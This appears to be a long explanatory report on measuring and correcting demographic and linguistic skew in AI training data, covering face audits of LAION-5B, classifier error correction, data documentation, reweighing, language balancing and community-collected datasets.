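LAION-5B contains web addresses and captions, not the images themselves. The researchers sampled 1,004,277 addresses and retrieved 464,161 images that still matched the original records. After discarding very small faces, they had 79,902 to analyse, of which 37,331 came from the English part.

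A random sample rarely matches the whole collection exactly. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p, measured on n faces, is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The margin is widest when p is 50%. For the English faces, this gives

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 37,331) = 0.0051, or ±0.51 percentage points

About 95 in 100 random samples of this size would give a share within that distance of the true one. The sample covers about 0.02% of the collection, but precision depends on how many faces are sampled, not on what fraction of the collection they make up.

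The formula assumes that the faces are a random sample of all the faces in the collection. But the researchers could not retrieve 54% of the images. Suppose White people make up 55% of the faces in the retrieved images and 45% in the lost ones. If both sets have equally many faces per image, the share in the whole collection is

0.46 × 55% + 0.54 × 45% = 49.6%

The lost images would thus shift the result by 5.4 points, more than ten times the margin of error. This matters more for explaining an older model that learned from pictures no longer online than for someone downloading the collection today, because a new download would lack many of the same images.

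### Two classifiers, two answers

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues labelled the faces with two programs, DeepFace and a classifier trained on the FairFace photographs. Both programs classified more faces as male than female, and more as White than as any other group, but their results differed on much else.

| | FairFace | DeepFace |
|---|---|---|
| Male faces | 57–61% | Over 70% |
| Age group favoured within the 20–39 range | 20–29 | 30–39 |
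| Middle Eastern and Asian faces | More Middle Eastern, fewer Asian | Fewer Middle Eastern, more Asian |
| Black women, given the shares of Black people and women | Slightly over-represented | Under-represented |
| Accuracy for gender in the program's own tests | 94% | 97.4% |

FairFace's and DeepFace's estimates of the male share of LAION's faces differ by at least nine percentage points. If FairFace mislabelled 6% of the faces and DeepFace 2.6%, as in their tests, their labels could differ for at most 8.6%. At least one program must therefore have made more mistakes on these faces than its published accuracy suggests.

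Both programs may share the same errors, so Dominguez-Catena and colleagues recommend checking the results against labels assigned by people or against how the people pictured describe themselves.

### Correcting for mistaken labels

Two numbers describe how well a classifier recognises a group. Sensitivity is the share of the group's members that it labels correctly, and specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves out. The share it reports is

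observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging gives the correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier labels 10% of faces as belonging to a group, with a sensitivity of 0.75. If its specificity is 0.97, the true share is 0.07 / 0.72, or 9.7%. If its specificity is 0.93, the true share is 0.03 / 0.68, or 4.4%. The table shows the results for a collection of 1,000 faces.

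| | Specificity 0.97 | Specificity 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual members of the group | 97 | 44 |
| Members the classifier recognises | 73 | 33 |
| Other people it mistakes for members | 27 | 67 |
| Total it assigns to the group | 100 | 100 |

When a group is rare, most items in the collection are non-members, so a small drop in the classifier's specificity can add many false positives. An audit can therefore make the group look more than twice as common as it is.

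The same formula gives a rough range for the share of White people in LAION-5B. In its tests, FairFace gave the right race for 93.7% of White people and 75.4% of others. For an observed White share of 55%, the true share would be 44% if the program labelled every misread non-White person "White", and 59% if it always confused them with another non-White group. Both figures are far above one-sixth, but the range is 15 points wide and assumes that the test accuracies hold for LAION's pictures.

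Hand-checking a random sample from the collection itself would replace that assumption with a measurement, but the sample needs to be large. Suppose people label 500 faces from outside the group in the first example and find that the classifier was right about 97% of them. The margin of error on that figure is 1.5 points, so the specificity could be between 95.5% and 98.5%, and the true share of the group between 7.8% and 11.6%. Checking more faces by hand would narrow this range, but adding another million faces to the audit wouldn't. Even with a larger sample, the people checking would disagree about some of the faces.

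### Do groups and traits go together?

A collection with equal numbers of men and women could still show the men angry and the women smiling. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues measured such links with a statistic called Ducher's Z. It starts from the overlap one would expect if two traits were unrelated, which is the product of their shares. When the traits appear together more often than that,

Z = (actual overlap − expected overlap) / (largest possible overlap − expected overlap)

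Suppose 60% of faces are men, 5% are angry and 4% are both. The expected overlap is 0.60 × 0.05, or 3%. The overlap can't exceed 5%, because only 5% of the faces are angry. So

Z = (4 − 3) / (5 − 3) = 0.5

When the traits appear together less often than expected, the denominator is the expected overlap minus the smallest possible overlap. In this example, 40% of the faces are women and 1% are angry women. The expected overlap is 2% and the smallest possible is zero, so the Z for women is (1 − 2) / (2 − 0), or −0.5. Z ranges from −1, when the overlap is as small as possible, to 1, when it is as large as possible.

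In the audit, Z was 0.42 for men and anger. If 60% of the faces are men, this means that men make up about 77% of the angry faces, compared with 80% in the example. The link between women and happiness was weaker, at 0.19. Links between race and emotion were small and often differed between the two programs.

The researchers put the 95% range for men and anger at 0.40 to 0.43. They calculated it by repeatedly resampling the faces they already had, so it accounts for chance variation but not for mislabelled expressions. The program that labelled emotions was right only 66.4% of the time on its own test. If it labels neutral men as angry more often than neutral women, some of the 0.42 comes from the program rather than the pictures.

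### Searching a corpus and tracing an answer

One can measure text more directly, because a computer can count exact phrases without guessing anything about the people involved. Infini-gram, a search engine for very large corpora, sorts every position in a corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the program can count them without reading the whole corpus. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* and *Infini-gram mini*, both from 2025, describe similar search systems.

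A researcher could use such a tool to compare how often "he is a nurse" and "she is a nurse" occur. The count would be exact, but it would miss sentences like "the nurse finished her shift" and include sentences that quote a stereotype to criticise it.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses infini-gram to search in the other direction, from a model's answer to its training data. It works with OLMo, a family of language models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all the training data. The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents. The tool finds the longest passages in an answer that also occur word for word in the training data, and keeps those with the rarest words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by how well they match the whole conversation. This takes about four and a half seconds for an average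 answer.

The documents are only moderately relevant. On a scale from 0 to 3, the first document in the list averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. GPT-4o gave these scores, and its ratings in an earlier round had mostly agreed with those of a human expert.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an answer. The model might have given the same answer without it. Missed sources are probably a more serious problem for research on bias, since a stereotype learned from thousands of differently worded sentences may produce no match at all. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace, which relies on exact matching, worked well on code fragments of seven tokens. On fragments longer than 15 tokens with renamed variables, it ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did.

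### Can software recognise biased language?

Other tools look for bias in wording. In June 2026, the Vector Institute (2026), a Canadian AI research institute, released UnBias-Plus, a free program for English text. It marks biased phrases, explains why it marked each one and suggests a neutral alternative. The institute recommends it for checking AI training data as well as news articles and job descriptions.

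*UnBias-Plus* (Radwan, ElKady et al., 2026) tested two versions of a bias-detection program on 175 biased and 175 unbiased samples from a collection of news texts. The smaller version found 85% of the words that human experts had marked as biased, and the larger one found 71%. A program that flagged every word would also find all the biased ones, so the results on the unbiased samples matter just as much.

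Another language model scored those results, giving 5 when the program correctly left an article alone and 2 when it wrongly called the article biased. The larger version averaged 4.16 and the smaller one 3.44. If every article had scored either 2 or 5, the larger version would have mislabelled about 28% of the unbiased articles and the smaller one about 52%. On the Vector Institute's own leaderboard, six of ten versions label unbiased articles as biased more than half the time.

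Such error rates make the program unsuitable for estimating how much of a corpus is biased. If 100 of 1,000 articles were biased, the larger version would wrongly flag about 252 of the other 900, even if it correctly flagged all 100 biased ones. The estimate would be 35% instead of 10%, and 72% of the flagged articles would be unbiased.

Radwan and colleagues describe the tool as an assistant for human reviewers, not a final authority, and they note that the same phrase can be biased in one setting and not in another. The tool was trained mainly on news, so its accuracy on forum posts or fiction could be quite different. A tool that looks for biased phrases can also miss a skew in proportions, because each sentence may be neutral on its own even if every engineer in the corpus is "he".

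### What do developers write down?

Measuring a collection is much easier when its makers have recorded where it came from. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, describe three common formats:

- A datasheet answers more than fifty questions about why someone made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, and what others should use it for.
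- A data statement covers text collections, and records which varieties of a language they contain and who the speakers were.
- A dataset nutrition label gives statistics, such as how common each value is and which values occur together.

A data statement for a web corpus could, for example, report how much of the text is in African American Language.

Documentation helps only if people read it. German Credit, a set of old loan records, is one of the three most popular datasets in research on algorithmic fairness. Many researchers have used it to test whether a method treats men and women equally, even though the existing documentation shows that borrowers' sex can't be reliably determined from the data. Fabris and colleagues found more than 200 datasets used in fairness research and wrote a short standard description of each to make such facts easier to find.

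More recent studies show that developers document technical facts much better than possible harms. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined datasets on several public sites. On average, 92% had a description of their contents and 95% listed tasks people had already used them for, but none analysed how the dataset might affect the people in it. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) also found thorough technical details but much less about privacy, law and limitations. Documentation for finished models is little better. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) sampled 100 of these documents from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found that about 60% mentioned bias and fairness, often superficially.

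The largest companies disclose even less about their data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main models. Twelve questions covered how the company acquired its data. Five covered the data's size, languages and subject areas, whether any outsider had access to them, and whether the company described them in enough detail for someone to rebuild the collection.

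| Company | How it acquired the data | What the data are like |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |

Eight of the 13 companies met none of the five criteria about the data themselves. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed only the size of their data, so at most two companies gave the mix of languages. None of the five criteria covers which groups of people appear in the data or how the data portray them, so even IBM's perfect score doesn't mean that anyone has measured racial skew in its collection.

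The average score on all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the drop occurred because Wan and colleagues had replaced more than half of the questions and made others stricter. They suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, but IBM's score shows that a company can disclose much more.

California and the European Union now require summaries of training data, but in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) considers the early ones too vague to show how the data might affect particular populations. Orr adds that a list of contents wouldn't explain why developers chose them or how their web crawlers prioritise pages.

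### What can outsiders learn about a secret corpus?

Companies that keep their training data secret often publish their tokeniser, because customers pay by the token and want to estimate the cost. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) shows that a tokeniser contains clues about the text used to build it. A tokeniser usually merges the most common pair of characters first, so the order of its merges shows which pairs were more common in that text.

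Take a corpus of English and Spanish, with invented numbers. Suppose "th" makes up 3% of letter pairs in English and 0.1% in Spanish, while "ci" makes up 0.5% in English and 1.5% in Spanish. If the tokeniser merged "th" before "ci", then "th" was more common in the mixture. With e as the share of English,

3e + 0.1(1 − e) > 0.5e + 1.5(1 − e)

This holds only if e is more than about 36%. Each further merge adds another condition, and thousands of them can narrow the estimate to a small range. The researchers applied this method to commercial tokenisers and estimated that books made up 7–26% of the text used to train them.

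The estimate describes the text used to build the tokeniser, which may differ from the text used to train the model. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes another method that works backwards from the text a model generates. The survey suggests such methods could give a rough picture of a closed model's subject areas, languages and possible biases.

Other techniques test whether a model learned from a particular text or author. None of these methods can yet replace an audit of the corpus. Someone who knows that 5% of a corpus is in Spanish still doesn't know whether the Spanish text comes from novels or advertisements, or how it describes Spanish speakers.

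## Can a skewed collection be corrected after it has been gathered?

An audit may find that a hiring dataset contains few successful women or that a corpus has very little Swahili text. Gathering new data is slow and expensive, so developers often try to correct the data they already have. They can change how much each example counts, how often it appears, which label it has or how it is worded.

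### Reweighing

Suppose an employer hired 360 of 600 male applicants (60%) and 120 of 400 female applicants (30%). A model trained on these records will tend to favour men. Deleting the sex column may not help, because other details can reveal a person's sex. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2012) trained a model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The gap between the shares of men and women it classed as high earners was 16.5 percentage points with the sex column and 16.7 without it.

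Reweighing keeps every record but changes how much it counts in training. Each example gets the weight

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

Each weight is the share of examples that would have a given group and label if the two were statistically independent, divided by the share that actually have them. Women are 40% of the applicants, the employer hired 48% of all applicants, and hired women are 12% of all applicants, so the weight for hired women is (0.40 × 0.48) / 0.12 = 1.6.

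| | Number | Share in the data | Share if independent | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, hired | 360 | 36% | 28.8% | 0.80 | 288 |
| Men, rejected | 240 | 24% | 31.2% | 1.30 | 312 |
| Women, hired | 120 | 12% | 19.2% | 1.60 | 192 |
| Women, rejected | 280 | 28% | 20.8% | 0.74 | 208 |

After weighting, the hiring rate is 48% for both men (288/600) and women (192/400). During training, the procedure multiplies each example's loss by its weight, so a mistake about a hired woman counts twice as much as one about a hired man.

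Reweighing does not correct biased features. If managers gave women worse reviews for equal work, those reviews stay in the data. Reweighing also does not identify who was wronged, because all 280 rejected women get the same weight, whether they were unqualified or rejected out of prejudice.

The recruiter with a double standard shows how this can go wrong. A score of 60 was enough for the job, but the recruiter required 80 from graduates of the historically Black college. Suppose the training data contain 100 applicants from the Black college and 100 from elsewhere. In each group, 10 scored at least 80, 40 scored between 60 and 79, and 50 scored below 60. Of those who scored between 60 and 79, the recruiter hired all 40 from other colleges and rejected all 40 from the Black college.

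A model that is given each applicant's college can still fit these decisions perfectly under any weights, so it can keep the double standard. If the college is withheld, the model has to make the same decision for everyone in the band. Reweighing gives the 40 hired applicants a weight of 0.6 each, for a total of 24, and the 40 rejected ones 0.78 each, for a total of 31. Because the rejected applicants have more total weight, the model rejects the whole band and requires a score of 80 from everyone. It now treats the colleges equally but rejects 80 capable people, whereas the recruiter rejected 40.

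### Changing the examples

**Resampling** produces the same balance for training methods that can't use weights. In the hiring example, software would keep 288 of the 360 hired men and repeat some of the 120 hired women's records until there were 192. This discards information about the men who are dropped, and the repeated records add no new information about women. If the employer had hired only six women, each would have to appear about 24 times, and the model might memorise those six people.

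Kamiran and Calders also tested a version that removes or repeats the borderline cases first. On the census data, it reduced one model's gap between men and women from 16.5 to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from about 86% to 84%.

**Relabelling** changes the recorded decisions. The number of people whose labels must change in each group is

gap × men × women / total = 0.30 × 600 × 400 / 1,000 = 72

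Relabelling 72 rejected women as "hired" and 72 hired men as "rejected" brings the hiring rate for both groups to 48%. To choose them, Kamiran and Calders train a preliminary model and select the rejected women it scores highest and the hired men it scores lowest. But this model learns from the same prejudiced decisions, so it may give the lowest scores to the women those decisions harmed most. The method can also mark men as unsuitable when there was nothing wrong with hiring them.

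Relabelling makes a loss of accuracy hard to interpret. A model that learned the new labels perfectly would match only 85.6% of the original labels, because relabelling changed 144 of the 1,000. If the original labels were prejudiced, some of that lost accuracy is an improvement. Kamiran and Calders still measure accuracy against the original labels, because any other standard would require assumptions about who had been mislabelled.

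**Counterfactual augmentation** adds a copy of each relevant sentence with the group terms swapped, so "he is an engineer" is joined by "she is an engineer". The method can create false statements, for example by changing "women" to "men" in a sentence about when women won the right to vote. It is also poorly suited to dialects, which differ in grammar and spelling, not just in a few words that software can swap.

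**Using only recent data** helps if discrimination has declined, but it rarely removes the skew. Kamiran and Calders cite US figures showing that women's earnings rose from 62% of men's in 1970 to 80% in 2004. Using only the 2004 records would still leave a 20% pay gap, about half the 1970 gap. Discarding older records also leaves fewer examples, and in predictive policing it can speed up the feedback loop.

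### Giving small languages a larger share

Language models need a different kind of balancing, because some languages have thousands of times more text than others. In a mix of English and other languages used in Southeast Asia, sampling in proportion to the available text would make the training data 94.3% English, according to *Equity with Efficiency* (2026). Developers usually raise each language's size to a power α between 0 and 1:

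share of a language = its size^α / sum of every language's size^α

With α = 1, each language's share matches its share of the available text, and with α = 0 every language gets an equal share. The table uses α = 0.3 for three invented languages and a training run of 1,000 billion tokens.

| Text available (billion tokens) | Natural share | Share with α = 0.3 | Times the model reads the text |
|---|---|---|---|
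| 900 | 90% | 57% | 0.6 |
| 90 | 9% | 28% | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1% | 15% | 14.7 |

*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) still uses this exponent, which gives English 19.4% of the training text in a mix of 12 languages and 5.7% in a mix of 200.

Giving scarce text a larger share of the training data means repeating it, and a model that reads the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text. Earlier research found that when the whole dataset repeats, up to about four passes are nearly as useful as fresh text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 experiments in which only the scarce text repeated, for example a little German mixed with plenty of English. The best number of passes reached 15 to 20, because the fresh English text delayed memorisation.

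The smallest language in the table is just within that range, but a training run three times as long would repeat its text 44 times. Larger models also tolerated less repetition, and the largest in the study had only 805 million adjustable numbers.

Loosening a quality filter can work better than training repeatedly on the data that passes a stricter one. Sedova and colleagues compared training on the top 1% of an English collection with training on a larger selection of slightly lower quality. In a long training run, the larger selection reduced the loss from 2.80 to 2.33.

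In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) question whether balancing languages is worthwhile. They trained models on up to 400 languages, always with 40% English, and divided the rest either in natural proportions or with α at about 0.3, which gives small languages a larger share. With 400 languages, the model trained on natural proportions scored 49.6% on English tests and the more balanced model scored 42.1%, although both had read the same amount of English. The researchers suggest that English benefits from related languages such as German and French, whose share shrinks when the smallest languages get more. They also found that heavy sampling of tiny languages adds noisy text, and they advise developers to clean and enlarge those collections instead.

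Those English scores don't measure what speakers of the small languages gain. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) reports that, in a multilingual model, stronger balancing reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 3.55 to 3.22 in a language with little text, but increased it from 7.47 to 8.42 in one with a lot. The developers cared more about the large languages, so they didn't give the small ones extra weight.

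Sampling a dialect more heavily is even less likely to help if the examples are poor. Many of the C4 texts that software labelled as African American Language (AAL) were lists of search terms, so giving all of these texts more weight would teach the model more search terms as well as more AAL.

### Balancing a billion captioned pictures

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) report the largest test of balancing on image models. They trained more than 150 CLIP models, most of them on a billion captioned pictures. Their algorithm extends reweighing to many groups and labels at once. It gives each picture-caption pair a weight between 0 and 1, which is the chance that the pair is kept. To equalise the numbers of men and women and remove links between gender and occupation, they had to drop about 10% of the pairs.

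Balancing reduced both kinds of skew, but at different speeds. Models trained on the original data tended to favour "man" over "woman" even for pictures that gave no clue to gender. This tendency depended mainly on the most recent training data, so using balanced data for only the final 10% of training reduced it substantially. The links between gender and occupation changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that came first or last. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore recommend balancing from the start.

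Indirect links are harder to remove. For example, a model may connect pilots with men through cockpits and other machinery. The researchers tried to break such links by also balancing words like "computer" and "briefcase". This reduced the general preference for "man" but made the occupational bias worse, probably because the algorithm could not meet so many conditions at once.

In a longer run on 10 billion examples, the researchers showed a newer type of model one man and one woman and asked which of them had a given occupation. The table shows the largest difference for any occupation between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman.

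| Test photographs | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| UTKFace | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| MIAP | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |

On the FairFace photographs, a split of about 69 to 31 became 65 to 35. Balancing did not harm the model's other abilities in this run, and its accuracy at recognising objects rose from 77.0% to 77.5%. In the smaller runs, balancing had made models worse at matching pictures with captions, because it removed many pictures of people.

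The study balanced only perceived gender, so it provides little evidence about race. *Position* also reports that no current training method lets developers reliably set the proportion of women in a model's output.

### Finding and removing bias in web text

Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, tried to reduce bias in a sample of more than 3 million English documents from Common Crawl. Their software worked in three steps:

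1. It searched for 97 words that can describe a group, such as "Asian" and "blind", and used a classifier to exclude other meanings, as in "Asian cuisine" or "blind date".
2. A second classifier judged whether each sentence portrayed the group positively, neutrally or negatively.
3. The software removed negative sentences until they made up at most 1% of those about each group.

Afterwards, "terrorist" was less than half as common in sentences about Arab people, while "generosity" was slightly more common. Unlike a simple word list, the method can keep a harmless sentence that contains a loaded word.

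But a negative sentence can be true. One sentence counted as negative towards white people reported that three white men had made racist comments while assaulting someone. Typical words in negative sentences about Black people included "cops", "shot" and "misconduct". The 1% limit would probably remove much of the reporting on police violence, and a model trained on the remaining text could learn less about racism. Udagawa and colleagues did not train such a model, so the effect on its behaviour is unknown. Searching for group words also misses biased text that never mentions the group.

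Such tests are rare because pretraining is expensive. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, used a small model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by age 13. Training it takes about 30 hours on one graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, a widely used language model from 2018. They changed the corpus in several ways and trained a new model on each version.

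| Change to the corpus | Effect on bias | Effect on language skills |
|---|---|---|
| Add copies of sentences with gender words swapped | Clear fall | Slower learning, but little difference by the end |
| Duplicate the same number of random sentences | Small fall | Same as above |
| Use a language model to swap references to race and gender at random | Larger fall than from swapping gender words | Slight gain |
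| Use a language model to rewrite toxic sentences | Small fall | Slight gain |
| Delete toxic sentences | Clear fall | Slight loss |
| Delete the same number of harmless sentences | Smaller fall than from deleting toxic ones | Same as above |

The duplicated and harmless sentences served as controls. They indicate that the bias fell mainly because of what the researchers swapped or deleted, not because the corpus changed size.

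The results are less certain to carry over to chatbots. Debiasing affected the small model's bias and language skills much as it affected BERT's, with a correlation of 0.98, but the comparison covered only a handful of methods applied after pretraining. The tests were also limited to English and measured only whether a model preferred stereotyped sentences to their opposites. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using small models to find promising methods, then testing those methods on larger models.

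Larger models have given less consistent results. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 language models, each with about a billion parameters, that differed only in their pretraining data. Removing Reddit text reduced gender bias on two tests, but it raised racial bias on one and lowered it on the other. Keeping only the top 10% of documents by quality score raised the overall stereotype score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another.

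Some of these differences may be due to chance. Yahia and colleagues also examined ten smaller models trained on identical data with different random starting points. The models' overall scores on the same test varied by 3.9 points, and their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4. Researchers who train only one model per corpus can easily mistake such variation for an effect of the data.

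### Should developers delete offensive text?

Deleting toxic sentences reduced bias in the BabyLM experiment, but the filters used to remove toxic text from real corpora also remove African American Language (AAL) and harmless pages about gay people. Deleting abusive text from the training data may also make a model harder to correct later.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained language models on C4 mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The table gives the average toxicity of the models' output, as scored by software on a scale from 0 to 100.

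| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | C4 and 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Further training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Further training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic, but it also made every treatment more effective. Li and colleagues found that it gave the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which the treatments could then suppress. Steering, which changes numbers inside the model as it writes, became less effective again when more than 10% of the training text came from 4chan. Strong steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one trained on 4chan text.

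The study gives good reason not to assume that cleaner data always produces a safer chatbot. It gives weaker support for adding abusive text, because the models were small and toxicity is only one kind of harm. A polite answer can still contain a stereotype. The study also didn't test whether ordinary discussions of racism, which filters often remove, would help in the same way.

Developers can also rewrite offensive passages instead of deleting them. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that this reduced the probability of toxic output from GPT2-XL, an older language model, from 0.42 to 0.18. In the BabyLM experiment, rewriting reduced stereotypes only a little, possibly because the rewriting model introduced its own biases. Rewriting also replaces people's wording with a model's, which could make the corpus more uniform.

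A third option is to keep the text but label it. In a method that Li and colleagues included for comparison, developers mark each passage as toxic or non-toxic before pretraining and later prompt the model for non-toxic text. This cut toxicity from 41.4 to 19.0 on one test but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on another. The method removes nobody's writing, but a classifier that mistakes AAL for abuse will still mislabel it.

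### Can post-training do the job instead?

Post-training is much cheaper than pretraining, and it is the only option for developers who adapt another company's model. But it may leave the original associations in place. Yahia and colleagues measured stereotypes in more than 780 saved versions of language models. In one model, the stereotype score rose most steeply during the first 7% of pretraining and changed little in post-training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examined cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those people make. It found that models mostly kept their biases from pretraining, even when researchers trained them further on different sets of instructions.

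Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. Their evidence supports only part of this. Standard post-training left most stereotypes intact, but the researchers did not find a dependable way to remove them earlier in their study of 25 pretraining corpora. Their main tests compared the probabilities that models assigned to prewritten sentences, so a chatbot's answers could improve more than these scores suggest.

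Post-training does change what a chatbot will say openly. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Meta's Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. When they asked directly whether "black" was related to things like guilt or weapons, the share of biased answers fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. They also asked the model to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". An unbiased model would pair "black" with the negative word half the time. Llama did so 64.1% of the time before post-training and 91.4% after.

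Sun and colleagues traced the difference to how the model processed the words. In the pairing task, a smaller post-trained Llama model represented "black" and "white" mostly as colours, so the words probably didn't trigger what it had learned about avoiding racism. When the researchers changed the model's internal numbers to represent race, biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Making a model ignore race can therefore backfire, just as deleting the sex column failed to remove the gender gap.

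The 91.4% figure probably overstates prejudice against people, because some of the pairings may reflect associations with the colour black. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the share was 38.5%, which is below chance.

Changing the training process doesn't guarantee a deeper repair either. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two methods for removing gender bias from the embeddings of single words. One altered finished embeddings, and the other changed how they were trained. Both were meant to make words such as "nurse" neutral along the direction that separates "he" from "she".

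Both methods worked by that measure, but "nurse" was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words that had originally been most biased and used software to sort them into two groups by similarity alone. The groups matched the original gender bias of 92.5% of the words after one method and 85.6% after the other. A hiring model that used these embeddings could still learn to prefer CVs with stereotypically male words, even if it never saw "he" or "she".

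## Can new collections gathered with communities fill the gaps?

Reweighing, resampling and relabelling all work on existing examples, so they do nothing for people who are missing from the data. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from northern New Zealand, where native speakers of Māori commonly pronounce *whakarongo* ("to listen") as "hakarongo" but spell it the standard way. Written Māori therefore doesn't show the pronunciation, however much weight developers give it, and a speech recogniser has to learn it from recordings of people who talk that way.

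### What dataset builders could learn from archivists

Archivists have long had to decide which records of a society to keep. Jo and Gebru (2019), in *Lessons from Archives*, argue that machine learning needs a similar specialism in collecting and labelling data. Developers usually start with whatever data is plentiful online, whereas archivists start with a written mission defining which people and subjects to cover, so they can see who is missing and look for them.

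Jo and Gebru also recommend the methods of community archives, where people choose what to contribute, describe it in their own words and restrict access to sensitive material. Institutions could share the cost, and several people could review each decision and record what they rejected.

Archives do not guarantee fairness. The colonial photographs, for example, mostly left Africans unnamed. Archivists also work with far smaller collections than language model developers do. The proposal is an argument about procedure, so evidence of whether it works has to come from projects that have tried something similar.

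### Ten thousand photographs with permission

Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes how data companies recruited and paid the participants. Everyone signed a consent form covering the use of their pictures in AI, and anyone can withdraw later and keep the money. Participants stated their own pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, so annotators did not have to guess them.

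The companies delivered 28,703 photographs for about $308,500, or $10.75 each. Sony's team rejected 6,868 for poor quality or breaking the project's rules, and 5,855 for problems with consent or copyright forms. It removed another 3,848 because the person who sent them might not be the person in the picture. Checking, legal work and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. Each published photograph therefore cost about $74, not counting the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers involved. Even at $10.75 each, a collection the size of LAION-400M would cost $4.3 billion.

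Fair pay may have attracted some of the fraud. The companies offered higher pay for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave impostors a reason to send in pictures of them. The suspicious photographs more often showed older or lighter-skinned people, so removing these photographs made the collection less balanced. About 45% of the remaining pictures come from Africa and 4% from Europe.

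FHIBE can reveal a gap in a model's performance but can't fill it. Its terms, set out by Hutiri and Hoag (2025) in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, forbid developers to train models on it, except for methods of detecting or reducing bias. It has been useful for finding out why models fail:

- Three face verification models were less accurate for people who use "she". Xiang and colleagues traced this to the group's more varied hairstyles. A developer could make the model cope better with changes of hair instead of collecting more women's faces.
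- Software for detecting people did better on darker skin in FHIBE but on lighter skin in another test collection. For one program, the difference in FHIBE disappeared among pictures where most of the body was visible. Poses and obstructions probably explain much of the gap.

FHIBE is too small for some comparisons. Dividing it by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups, half of which have nine pictures or fewer. Participants had to pass an English test, and residents of mainland China and four US states could not take part. People in FHIBE tend to stand near the camera and in the centre of the picture, which probably helps explain why many models did better on it than on photographs from the web.

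### Māori recordings for a Māori speech recogniser

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster belonging to five tribes in the far north of New Zealand, collected recordings to train its own model. Its staff first explained the project to elders and recorded them reading phrases aloud, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. A public campaign then drew more than 2,500 people, who read over 200,000 phrases in ten days. Because everyone read from a text, the phrases served as labels for the 300 hours of recordings. Mahelona and Jones (2020), in *Indigenous ASR*, report that this was enough to build the first speech recogniser for Māori.

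The usual measure of such a system is its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Te Hiku's error rate fell from 27% to 10% as its training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours. The team also switched to a newer type of model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the extra recordings.

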